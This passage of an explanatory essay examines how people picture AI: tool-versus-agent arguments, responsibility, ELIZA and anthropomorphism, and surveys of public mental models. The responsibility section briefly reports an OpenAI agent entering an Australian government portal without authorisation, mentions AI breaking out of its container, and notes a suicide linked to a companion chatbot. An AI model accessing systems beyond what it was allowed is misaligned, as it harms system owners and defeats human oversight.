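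The market argument has held up well. Staufer and colleagues' index shows how quickly companies have turned to agents. Claude Code's auto mode, which skips most requests for approval, is very close to what Gwern predicted from Amdahl's law. Even Narayanan and Kapoor agree that systems requiring human approval for every step will usually lose out. Companies also advertise how much their agents can do alone, sometimes before outsiders can check the claims. In May 2026 Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues called for independent evaluation in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*

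Language models got most of their broad knowledge from predicting text, the kind of training Gwern associates with tools. Only later did trial-and-error training make them good at long tasks. How much they learned from prediction is mildly encouraging for Bengio, who told 80,000 Hours in an interview that his method would require changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. But training a system only to predict doesn't guarantee that it will be safe. Gwern had thought the risk of a tool picking up dangerous planning was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, an early language model, proved good at imitating agents after learning only to predict text. According to Bengio, this happens because people with goals wrote the text and the model learns their patterns.

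Gwern admits that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow agents down. The best example is self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the more cautious companies did better in that market. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, did well, while Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures, and Cruise lost its licence and then fell behind. In social media, by contrast, competition pushed companies towards feeds that may have done great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is partly because everyone can see who caused a car crash, while the harm from a feed is hard to trace. So competition may well favour agents, but whether it favours carelessly built ones depends partly on who is held responsible when something goes wrong.

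### Who answers for what an agent does

The argument for describing AI as a tool is that this leads people to look for whoever made or used it, and stops a company from blaming the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers, the organisations that put AI to use, the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little reason to take care. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, says in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios about malign AI express fear without showing a way to realistic policy, although he accepts that AI can already break out of its container. Critics of human-like language would add that a phrase like "the AI decided" hides the people behind the decision.

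The objection is that whoever sets an agent to work may not foresee what it will do. Linford (2026) reports in *An OpenAI agent reached Canberra as AI oversight emerges* that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation in June 2026, and that Australia heard nothing about it for months. A burglar with a crowbar knows which door it will open, but a person who gives an agent a broad goal may have no idea that it will break in anywhere, so it seems unfair to blame them as if they had chosen each step.

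That is a good objection to treating agents exactly like crowbars, but someone can still be responsible for what an agent does. Negligence generally depends on whether someone should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not every step that led to it. After a few agents have entered systems without permission, a company can hardly call the next case unforeseeable. The law also holds people responsible for harm done by something other than a tool. In many countries, an employer must pay for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

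People can remain responsible for AI whatever they call it. Bengio writes that AI systems "seek" and "try" things, but explains that these words are shorthand for how training shapes behaviour. He says the words don't excuse developers, because companies chose the kind of training that produces this behaviour.

Calling an AI agent a tool can lead people to blame the wrong person. When someone is hurt with a hammer, people usually blame whoever swung it, not the company that made it. With an agent, the user may have typed one sentence, while the developer trained the model, chose its default permissions and had the best chance to learn how it misbehaves. A company that calls its agent "just a tool" may be shifting attention from itself to the user. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, say they are criticizing the systems,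 the companies behind them and compliant governments, not the personal ethics of users.

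## The view that seeing a mind in AI is the greater mistake

Clark and Shumer think people give AI too little credit. Other writers think people give it too much, because a program that writes like a person seems to have a person's thoughts and feelings. This mistake is usually called anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. The worry is almost as old as the chatbot, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who made it famous, had built one himself.

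### ELIZA and its users

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that people could converse with by typewriter. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program works so that readers will stop being impressed by it. The program scans a sentence for keywords and applies a template for the keyword it finds. Given "It seems that you hate me", it picks out "you" and "me", keeps whatever is between them, and adds a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". Any word could replace "hate", because the program does nothing with its meaning. If there is no keyword, the program produces an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

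ELIZA's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and credited the program with knowledge and insight they had supplied themselves.

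Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told this story as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. By 1976 he was alarmed. In passages from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he described his shock at how deeply people became emotionally involved with the program, and wrote that even brief use could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he was also shocked by therapists' interest in automated therapy and by the belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. The cognitive scientist Douglas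 Hofstadter later described the "ELIZA effect", people's tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted.

The secretary's request is weaker evidence of delusion than it may seem, because she knew what she was typing to, and people also want privacy when they write in a diary. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites 1990s research suggesting that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers without consciously believing that computers are like people. Weizenbaum had also told DOCTOR's users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and the replies quickly got worse when they stopped pretending. But he wrote in 1966 that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA wasn't human, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot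 Dedicated His Life*.

Weizenbaum's own remedy was to change the program. He thought DOCTOR kept conversations going but hid its misunderstandings, so he wrote a new version with rules that exposed them. When a user asked for the area of a ball, it first asked whether to treat the ball as a circle, and when the user said no, it asked about a sphere. Few people remember this version. Berry, Ciston and colleagues argue in *Inventing ELIZA* (2026) that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform and that most accounts reduce it to the simple therapist.

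### Misleading words and misleading products

The linguist Emily Bender thinks the words people use about AI encourage the same mistake. According to Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, she objects to "hallucination", the common term for a false statement that a model presents as true, because it suggests that a model perceives and experiences things. Bender and her co-authors also introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", in a paper claiming that language models stitch words together without reference to meaning. Lin points out that this claim was only one part of a broader criticism, which also covered the models' size, the origin of their training data and the harm that human-like text can do. Someone can accept the complaint about data and still think that models understand some of what they process.

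Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, has made a related argument about words such as "knows" and "believes". If somebody asks a language model who first walked on the Moon and it replies "Neil Armstrong", they will naturally say that the model knows the answer. Shanahan would say, more literally, that the model produced the words most likely to follow the question, given its training text. He doesn't object when people talk this way about ordinary gadgets, because nobody takes it literally, but people may take it literally when talking about language models.

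Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is more worried about how companies design their products. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) warned that AI could soon convincingly appear conscious. In a passage that Willison quotes, he fears that many people will believe the illusion so strongly that they will campaign for "AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship". He wants companies to build AI that never claims to have feelings, to suffer or to want a life of its own. In a newspaper column with the same title, Suleyman (2025) called the question of whether AI can really be conscious a distraction, because the illusion is enough to cause the problem.

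That last step is the weakest, because if an AI system did have feelings, training it never to mention them would remove one of the few signs. Suleyman's company also sells AI, which gives it a reason to oppose rights for AI. His case is stronger when it concerns users. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Belgian man who died by suicide after becoming close to a modern chatbot, also named ELIZA. He thought it was sentient and had asked it for moral advice about his anxiety over climate change. Nobody can tell from the outside what caused his death, but people who believe a program cares about them have more reason to follow its advice.

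### A video about companions

Researchers can test whether any of this persuades people that AI has a mind. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues recruited 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026). They randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were all under five minutes long and shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion, and an account of how language models learn from data. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

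Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. People who saw the companion video averaged 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking and knowledge (5.00 against 4.47) and for a group of capacities the researchers called emotional, which included having intentions and being self-aware (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings of bodily capacities hardly differed. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers drew some conclusions of their own.

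A short video can therefore lead people to see more of a mind in AI, though 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings compared with no video, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce anthropomorphism with a quick explanation. Contrary to a common fear, people who saw the tool video trusted the models' output more than people who saw the companion video did (4.77 versus 4.31).

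In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people, and the companion video had the same effect on the ratings. Participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from a made-up AI called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as Theta about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made people somewhat warier of replies that contradicted themselves. Its viewers agreed with 57 percent of them, compared with 62 percent among all participants. Using Theta also seems to have weakened the companion video's effect, since its viewers rated language models' thinking lower if they had already worked through the questions.

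### The same facts in different words

The companion video made different claims from the other two, so its effect doesn't show that wording alone misleads anyone. Hou and colleagues tested wording separately by editing published articles into two versions with the same content, one with human-like language and one without. In the human-like version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". In the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Some participants read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on Netflix or Amazon.

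Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans who passed a reading test answered questions before and after reading a text. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing is effective and whether AI is good for society. Of these participants, 718 read one of the edited texts.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can support the conclusion that there is no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on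 seven measures, was inconclusive on five and weakly favoured an effect on the one about teachers.

The experiment also tested whether human-like wording shifts blame away from people. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for a harm, such as a customer's wasted trip after a restaurant's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours. The combined results were evidence against human-like wording shifting the blame. For language models alone, the results were inconclusive on whether the wording affected how much participants blamed the AI.

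The remaining 97 people read excerpts about AI's dangers, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a factor of 37. Their views on replacing workers hardly changed, and the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising after a text about catastrophe. This part of the experiment only compared each person's answers before and after reading, and the questions about safety testing differed between the two, so some of that change may come from the questions. The change on AI's effect on society is more convincing because it rests on a single, simple question.

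Together, the two experiments suggest that what people hear about AI matters more than whether the words are human-like. This gives Suleyman some support, since people who use an app presented as a friend hear the companion video's claim every day. It is also evidence against the idea that changing a few words will quickly change people's opinions. But Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether AI has a mind, which is what Bender's objection to "hallucination" is about. Participants had also presumably spent years reading that AI "thinks" and "learns", so seven or eight more pages may have been too few to make a difference. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could still have an effect.

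### How many people think AI can feel

Anthis and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of American adults in 2021 and 2023, about 3,500 people in all. They defined sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In 2023, 18.8 percent said that some existing robots or AIs were sentient, 42.2 percent said none were and 39.0 percent weren't sure. The figures had not changed significantly since 2021, even though ChatGPT came out in between. According to Ladak and colleagues, fewer people, about 10 percent, thought ChatGPT itself was sentient.

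In 2023 most people did not believe that AI could feel, but most did not rule it out either. Science can't yet settle whether the 18.8 percent who did believe it were wrong, though Lin is confident that current language models have no conscious experience.

In the same survey, 38 percent favoured legal rights for sentient AI, which gives some support to Suleyman's fear about AI rights. But 69 percent wanted to ban the development of such AI. The question about rights also covered only AI that can feel, so a campaign for chatbot rights would first have to persuade people that chatbots are sentient.

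Survey results can depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. People in the 2023 survey gave language models an average of 32 out of 100 for having feelings. Ladak and colleagues also used a 0-to-100 scale, but asked 975 Americans about pleasure and pain, and had them rate AI systems alongside animals and objects. ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock, and none of the 14 AI systems averaged above 17. Perhaps people rate AI higher when they think about it alone and lower when they can compare it with an animal. Anyone who cites a single survey to show that the public sees minds in machines should therefore say how researchers asked the question.

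### Too much credit and too little

Lin describes six misconceptions about language models, including "just autocomplete" on one side and "thinks like a human" on the other. Most of them credit AI with too little, and two come in opposite versions. Five are easy to sort in this way:

| Subject | Too much credit | Too little credit | Lin's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | – | It is just autocomplete | A model that predicts words can still run a system that uses tools and responds to the results |
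| Originality | – | It produces the average of the internet | Bland output usually comes from settings that companies choose |
| Copying | – | It only repeats its training text | Most output recombines patterns, though models do sometimes copy |
| Memory | It learns from my chats and remembers me | It remembers nothing | A product may store information outside the model and feed it back in |
| Mind | It thinks like a human | It understands nothing | It can do many tasks well without human-like experience |

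The sixth misconception is that safety training is a filter developers could remove from a neutral model, when it actually changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills. This mistake doesn't clearly give AI too much credit or too little. The length of each column also doesn't show which mistakes are most common, since Lin doesn't count how many people make them. But Lin cites research finding that the public's metaphors for AI have become more human-like over time.

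The last row matters most here because both of its mistakes assume that skill and conscious experience go together. Some people see that AI writes well and conclude that it must be conscious, while others are sure it isn't and conclude that it can't do much. Lin would have both groups ask which tasks the system performs reliably and set aside whether it has feelings.

People's ratings separate feelings from the ability to plan and act to some extent. Ladak and colleagues asked how far each thing could feel pleasure and pain, and how far it could plan, work towards goals and control itself. Jennie, a robot puppy made to comfort people, scored highest of the 14 AI systems on feelings and lowest on planning and self-control. Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy and negotiates with human players, scored highest of the systems on planning and self-control, but below an ant.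 AgentGPT also scored below the ant, even though its description said it could carry out complex goals on its own. The question about self-control may have lowered these scores, since someone could think an agent is highly capable without thinking it has restraint. The ratings are weak evidence that people underrate agents, and a test of what people expect an agent to get done would be better evidence.

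Ratings of moral responsibility followed yet another pattern. Participants held a Tesla self-driving car about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, and scored it far higher on responsibility than on feelings. Ladak and colleagues worry that blaming a machine could let its developers escape responsibility. Lin describes a case that raised this issue, in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible for its own statements.

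Ladak and colleagues report averages, which can't show how many people both overrate AI's feelings and underrate its ability to act. But one person could make both mistakes. Suppose a man talks to a companion app every evening and feels guilty about leaving it alone overnight. He then connects it to his email so that it can book a restaurant, and assumes it will do nothing else until he types again. He is treating the app as something that can be lonely but can't act unasked. Weizenbaum would recognise the first mistake, and Clark or Shumer the second.

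The two worries are therefore compatible, and which mistake does more harm depends on the product. For a lonely teenager using a companion app that can only talk, believing that the app loves them is probably the more dangerous mistake. For an office that gives an agent access to its bank account, underestimating what the agent can do is likely to do more harm.

Correcting one mistake can encourage the other. Someone who hears that AI is "only a machine" may conclude that it can't act on its own, while Clark uses "creature" to warn about AI's behaviour, but the word also suggests feelings. Hou and colleagues found some sign of this second effect, since people who had read about AI's dangers then used more human-like language to describe a conversation with a chatbot. Telling people that an agent can send emails overnight without asking would be safer, because it describes what the agent can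 do and leaves open whether it feels anything.

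## What people picture when they hear "AI"

OpenAI has complained that most people think of AI as chatbots and better search. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, first asked people what comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, but most people gave a different one.

### The first thing that comes to mind

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 American adults for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories.

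| First thing that came to mind | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and language models | 6% |
| The internet or technology in general | 4% |
| A negative view of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |
| Virtual assistants | 2% |
| AI agents | Under 0.5% |
| Other answers | 16% |
| No answer | 8% |

Eleven smaller categories, including social media, medical care and scams, each drew 2 percent or less.

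Chatbots are by far the largest group, but at 29 percent they are well short of a majority. Adding language models, search engines and virtual assistants brings the total to 40 percent, or about 43 percent of the people who gave an answer. OpenAI's "most of the world" is therefore too strong, at least as a description of what Americans think of first. Still, more than three times as many people thought of chatbots as of robots and science fiction, the older image of AI.

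Fewer than one person in 200 thought of agents first in the month that Shumer published his essay about what agents can do.

A person's first thought about AI is only part of how they understand it. Someone who thinks first of a car when asked about vehicles still knows about ships. Pew also counted brand names as chatbots, so a programmer who wrote "Claude" with Claude Code in mind would count toward the 29 percent. Some people who answered "the internet", meanwhile, may well picture something that waits for a question. The share of Americans who picture AI as a chatbot could therefore be higher or lower than 29 percent.

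The question's wording may also have affected the answers. On its website, Pew Research Center describes the question as asking what *technology* comes to mind, but people saw the words "type of artificial intelligence", which may have led them to name a kind of product. A question about what AI does might have produced more answers about writing, spying or taking jobs.

People don't simply name the AI they meet most often. Six in ten told Pew they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, compared with half who use chatbots, yet only 3 percent named search engines. Perhaps they see the summaries as part of Google and chatbots as AI itself.

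Pew's respondents may also know more about technology than other Americans. Pew calculates that its response rate was about 3 percent, counting everyone who declined to join its panel or later dropped out. It tries to correct for this by weighting answers to match the population on things like age, education and how often people use the internet.

### What counted as AI before ChatGPT

In 2019 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, published a survey experiment on what Americans thought AI was. According to *General attitudes toward AI*, the researchers gave each of 2,000 people one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics), deliberately left undefined, and asked which of ten technologies used it. All ten used AI or machine learning.

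More than half of the respondents given the term "AI" ticked social robots (64 percent), virtual assistants such as Siri (63 percent), driverless cars (56 percent), smart speakers (55 percent) and drones that fly without a human controller (54 percent). Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. People were more likely to recognise AI in products that move or talk than in features of websites.

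So Americans had no trouble imagining a machine that acts by itself, but they pictured one with wheels or propellers. Today's agents mostly work inside software, where people in that experiment were least likely to notice AI.

The percentages are probably too low, because some people weren't paying attention. Even among those given the term "robotics", only 62 percent ticked social robots. In *Appendix C*, the researchers linked missed items like this to unusually short or long completion times. But inattention can't explain the whole pattern, since people gave clearly different answers for different terms. Social robots were the only technology they ticked about equally often under all four terms.

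Another possible explanation is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling something AI once it becomes commonplace. *How Americans View AI Tools* (Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) found that only six in ten Americans said chatbots, virtual assistants and talking humanoid robots were examples of AI, and suggested that people may save the word for "whatever we don't have yet". Pew's result sixteen months later counts against this explanation for chatbots, because about half of Americans used them by then and they were still what people most often thought of as AI.

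More than half of the people in the 2019 experiment ticked driverless cars, while under 0.5 percent named them in Pew's later survey. The difference may come from how the questions were asked, because the 2019 study showed people a list, and it is much easier to recognise something on a list than to come up with it unprompted. Many people who would never name an agent first might likewise recognise a description of one.

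### Tools, brains and search engines

A metaphor can reveal more than a first association because it usually comes with a reason. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them finish the sentence "AI is like". In 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20.

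| Metaphor | Share | Change over the period | From one participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear trend | "a very smart scientific calculator" |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend | "an external brain you can access" |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell | "if google pretended to be a human" |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose | "having a personal assistant" |
| Robot | 8% | Rose | "robot that tries to think" |
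| Computer | 7% | Fell | "a computer actively thinking" |

The other 14 groups included libraries, genies, children, pets and thieves. No single image came close to dominating. The tool picture makes up about 31 percent of the answers if it includes comparisons with tools, search engines, computers and libraries. This count is rough because someone who calls AI "a computer actively thinking" may mean more than a tool.

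Over the same period the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent. Friends, teachers and assistants became more common, and computers and search engines less common. Average warmth also rose, by 41 percent. How far this supports Weizenbaum's fear that people see a mind in the machine depends on how Cheng and colleagues scored the answers. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". One participant wrote that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer". That compares AI to a human being, but the reason fits the chatbot picture and doesn't suggest that the participant thinks AI has feelings.

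The move from search engines to assistants could even mean that people's mental models were improving. A search engine only returns results, but another participant described an assistant as something "you can delegate certain tasks to", which fairly describes an agent.

The average competence score fell by 8 percent even though the models were getting better. This may be partly because some of the metaphors that scored highest on competence became less common: computers, search engines, and people who combine materials into something new, such as painters or chefs. A participant who switched from "computer" to "friend" could lower the average without thinking AI was any less capable.

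The study is best read as a record of 2023 and 2024. In the judgement of Toner and colleagues, agents still failed too often to be of much use when the study ended, and few participants would therefore have had one to compare AI with.

Anyone who repeats the study today will face a new problem, because agents can now fill in questionnaires. *LLM pollution* means answers from language models mixed in with answers from people. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), researchers tested what agents can do using a survey they had designed for humans. Its opening question asked for up to five words or phrases that people associate with "AI". Cheng and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, which makes it harder to bring in an answer from ChatGPT, but an agent that can type into the box itself wouldn't need to paste.

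### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about what chatbots do and how they work. They published the full dataset, and Punya Mishra, a professor at Arizona State University, analysed it in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

Nearly everyone knew what a chatbot is for. Asked to choose from a list, 86 percent said that chatbots "write and answer questions with text". Far fewer knew what happens when someone asks one a question:

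- 45 percent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database
- 28 percent chose the answer that the survey counted as correct, "guessing what words should come next"
- 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses
- 6 percent thought a person in the background writes each answer.

Regular users did no better than anyone else. Only 27 percent of them chose the correct answer, and 44 percent chose the database. Kempton found something similar with thermostats, where years of daily use did not correct a wrong theory of what the dial does. A chatbot's reply looks much the same whether it came from a database or from a prediction, so more frequent use won't reveal the difference.

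The database theory is especially misleading about errors, because a database may be out of date or incomplete but doesn't normally make up a court case. Only 51 percent of people knew that AI "hallucination" means inventing false information, and 21 percent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Mishra worries that people who believe the database theory will trust AI's answers too much. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a survey question about trust.

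The "correct" answer is an incomplete account of many AI products because it describes the language model but not the software around it. That software may search the web before the reply appears, so people who think AI looks things up are partly right about those products. The answer leaves out even more of what an agent does. Someone who knew only that the model guesses words could answer the question correctly but still picture AI as a chatbot, and would have little reason to expect the agent in the log-in example to repair the program.

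The question about what chatbots do had a similar problem. Four percent of people answered that chatbots manage spreadsheets, which counted as wrong. But companies increasingly sell chatbots and agents under the same name, so someone who had watched ChatGPT update a spreadsheet could reasonably have chosen that answer.

People can disagree about what a chatbot is connected to even when they all know that it answers questions. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) looked at chatbots with plugins, which are add-ons that link a chatbot to other services. The researchers asked participants to draw where their data went, and found four mental models. In three of them, data passed between the chatbot and the company that owns it. The fourth was the only one in which data went straight from the chatbot to the plugins. The researchers called it "Agent", which describes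 the chatbot's place in the flow of data and doesn't mean that participants imagined it working alone for hours.

People may not notice these gaps in their knowledge. In *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings*, a British government survey of 1,189 adults, 97 percent had heard of AI, 17 percent said they could explain it in detail, and another 63 percent said they could partly explain it. These figures don't show how good the explanations would have been. If Britons are anything like the Americans in the Searchlight survey, many would have described a database.

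### Whose life people have in mind

Two people who picture the same chatbot may still answer a question about AI differently, because one is thinking about their own work and the other about the country. In 2025 the pollster Ipsos found Americans split 42 percent to 41 percent on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That same year, Pew found that 50 percent were concerned about AI and 10 percent were excited.

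*What Do People Really Think About AI?* examines why such results differ. In October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 American adults about the Ipsos statement that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of when they answered. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured something futuristic they had never used.

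What separated the optimists from the pessimists was whose life they had considered.

| | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought only about effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| People who also considered society (36% of the sample) | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven overstates the difference a little when it calls the two groups' answers almost exactly opposite, because nearly a third of the people who considered society still agreed. But the gap is much too big to be chance, even though that group had only about 180 people.

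The cause of the gap is harder to establish. Second Raven writes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. But the interviewer asked what they had in mind only after they had answered, and someone who already disliked AI might mention job losses to justify an answer they had given for another reason. Researchers could settle this by asking a random half of the participants to think about society before they answer.

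A person who thinks AI does more harm than good may have the same product in mind as someone who happily uses it every day. The critic might be thinking of people who used to write cover letters for a living, while the user might be thinking of a cover letter they need written.

The study also suggests why agents rarely come up. Most people judged AI by whether it helped them find information, finish work or save time. That standard leaves out any AI that somebody else runs, such as the agents Clark describes at work inside Anthropic.

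### Whether people know about agents

Surveys that ask the public about agents are rare. Most pollsters ask about AI in general or about chatbots, and some name chatbots as examples when they ask about AI. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2026) reported that 90 percent of British adults had heard of "AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Co-Pilot, Claude, or Grok". People who knew those names only as chatbots would say yes, as would people who ran agents with them all day. Britain's Office for National Statistics avoids brand names in its survey, ONS (2026), but it first defines AI for respondents as a technology that learns to perform tasks by processing data. The definition makes the answers easier to compare, but they can't show what people pictured on their own.

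The best official figure on the use of AI agents comes from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. Without using the word "agent", DSIT (2026) asked about AI at work that decides and acts without step-by-step instructions, for example by setting goals or starting new tasks. In the previous three months, 19 percent of adults had used such AI, while 56 percent had used AI that answers in text or speech and 54 percent had used a digital assistant such as Siri or Alexa.

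Nineteen percent is a lot, given that the total includes pensioners and other people without jobs. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question. An office worker whose software automatically forwards customer complaints could easily say yes, although most researchers wouldn't call that an agent. The question could also miss people who use real agents, because somebody who uses one at home to book a holiday hasn't used a workplace system.

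Even if half of those people were mistaken, far more people would use agents than think of them first when they hear "AI". Pew's figure of under 0.5 percent comes from a different country and a very different question, so one number can't simply be subtracted from the other. But together they make it likely that some people use agents and still think of a chatbot when they hear "AI". That would be an easy mistake, since people often use agents through the same text box as a chatbot.

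People can also give clear opinions about AI that acts alone when a pollster describes the action. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* asked which tasks Americans would let AI do without human review or oversight. Sixty-five percent said they definitely wouldn't let it fly a plane they were on, and 57 percent definitely wouldn't let it choose military targets and fire weapons. The most acceptable task was negotiating the price of a major purchase, which only 28 percent were willing to allow. In April 2026, another YouGov survey found people wary of letting agents spend their money.

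Those answers show that people understand the idea of AI acting alone and that most of them dislike it, but not whether they know that such systems are already on sale. Someone who would refuse to let AI negotiate the price of a car might also assume that no AI could do it.

Academic research on the subject is at an early stage, and the meaning of "agent" is unclear there too. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 200 American adults about agents with social skills, which it illustrated with pictures of chatbots and robots. It defined its terms at the start because people outside the field might not know them. An ordinary chatbot could count as an agent in that study, so its results provide little evidence about systems that work unattended. The workshop proposal by Sanchez and colleagues lists newer work closer to that topic, including a study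 of what users know about an "agentic AI chatbot" and another on how people hand over long tasks to AI and to other people.

Researchers could avoid this problem by leaving the word out of their survey, as DSIT did, and asking people for predictions. They could describe someone who tells an AI to sort out a billing mistake and then closes the laptop, and ask whether the AI might still email the company that night. This would reveal more about people's mental models than asking whether they have heard of agents.

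## Why the chatbot came to stand for AI

People have been able to hold typed conversations with computers since ELIZA in the 1960s, but chatbots became part of everyday life only after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Several things could explain why so many people now think of AI as a chatbot. They use chatbots and overlook other kinds of AI, and companies copied ChatGPT's design. Conversation is also an old test of whether a machine can think, and films and news shape what people expect. In 2026, Pew asked Americans for the first time what comes to mind when they think of AI. No earlier figure shows when chatbots moved ahead of robots, so it is hard to prove that any one of these explanations is the cause.

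### Half of American adults use chatbots

People tend to think first of what they use. In February 2026, 49 percent of American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they use chatbots, up from 33 percent in August 2024. The real increase was probably bigger, because the 2024 survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, so someone who had tried one once could say yes. The 2026 survey asked whether they ever use one. About a quarter of adults now use a chatbot every day. ChatGPT is the most widely used, at 44 percent of adults, followed by Google's Gemini at 24 percent.

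| What people use chatbots for | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% |
| Tasks at work | 38% of those with jobs |
| Creating or editing images and videos | 24% |
| Medical advice | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% |
| News | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Companionship | 4% |

Most of these uses involve asking for something and reading the reply. Among people who use chatbots, 86 percent search for information with them. Someone who mainly uses AI this way would naturally picture it as a chatbot.

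But people don't always think of the kinds of AI they use. Thirty-five percent of adults have a smart speaker, such as an Amazon Echo, yet only 2 percent thought first of virtual assistants. People can also learn about chatbots without using them. Eighty-seven percent had heard at least a little about them, while 49 percent use them.

If people picture AI as a chatbot mainly because they use chatbots, then users should be more likely than other people to think of chatbots first. Adults under 30, 66 percent of whom use chatbots, should also name them much more often than people over 65, 23 percent of whom use them. This pattern would not prove that use is the cause, because some people may have tried a chatbot because they already thought of it as the main kind of AI.

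### AI that people overlook

Navigation apps and social media feeds also use AI, but drivers see only a route and Facebook users see only posts. If people don't notice the AI in these products, they are more likely to think of chatbots when they think of AI.

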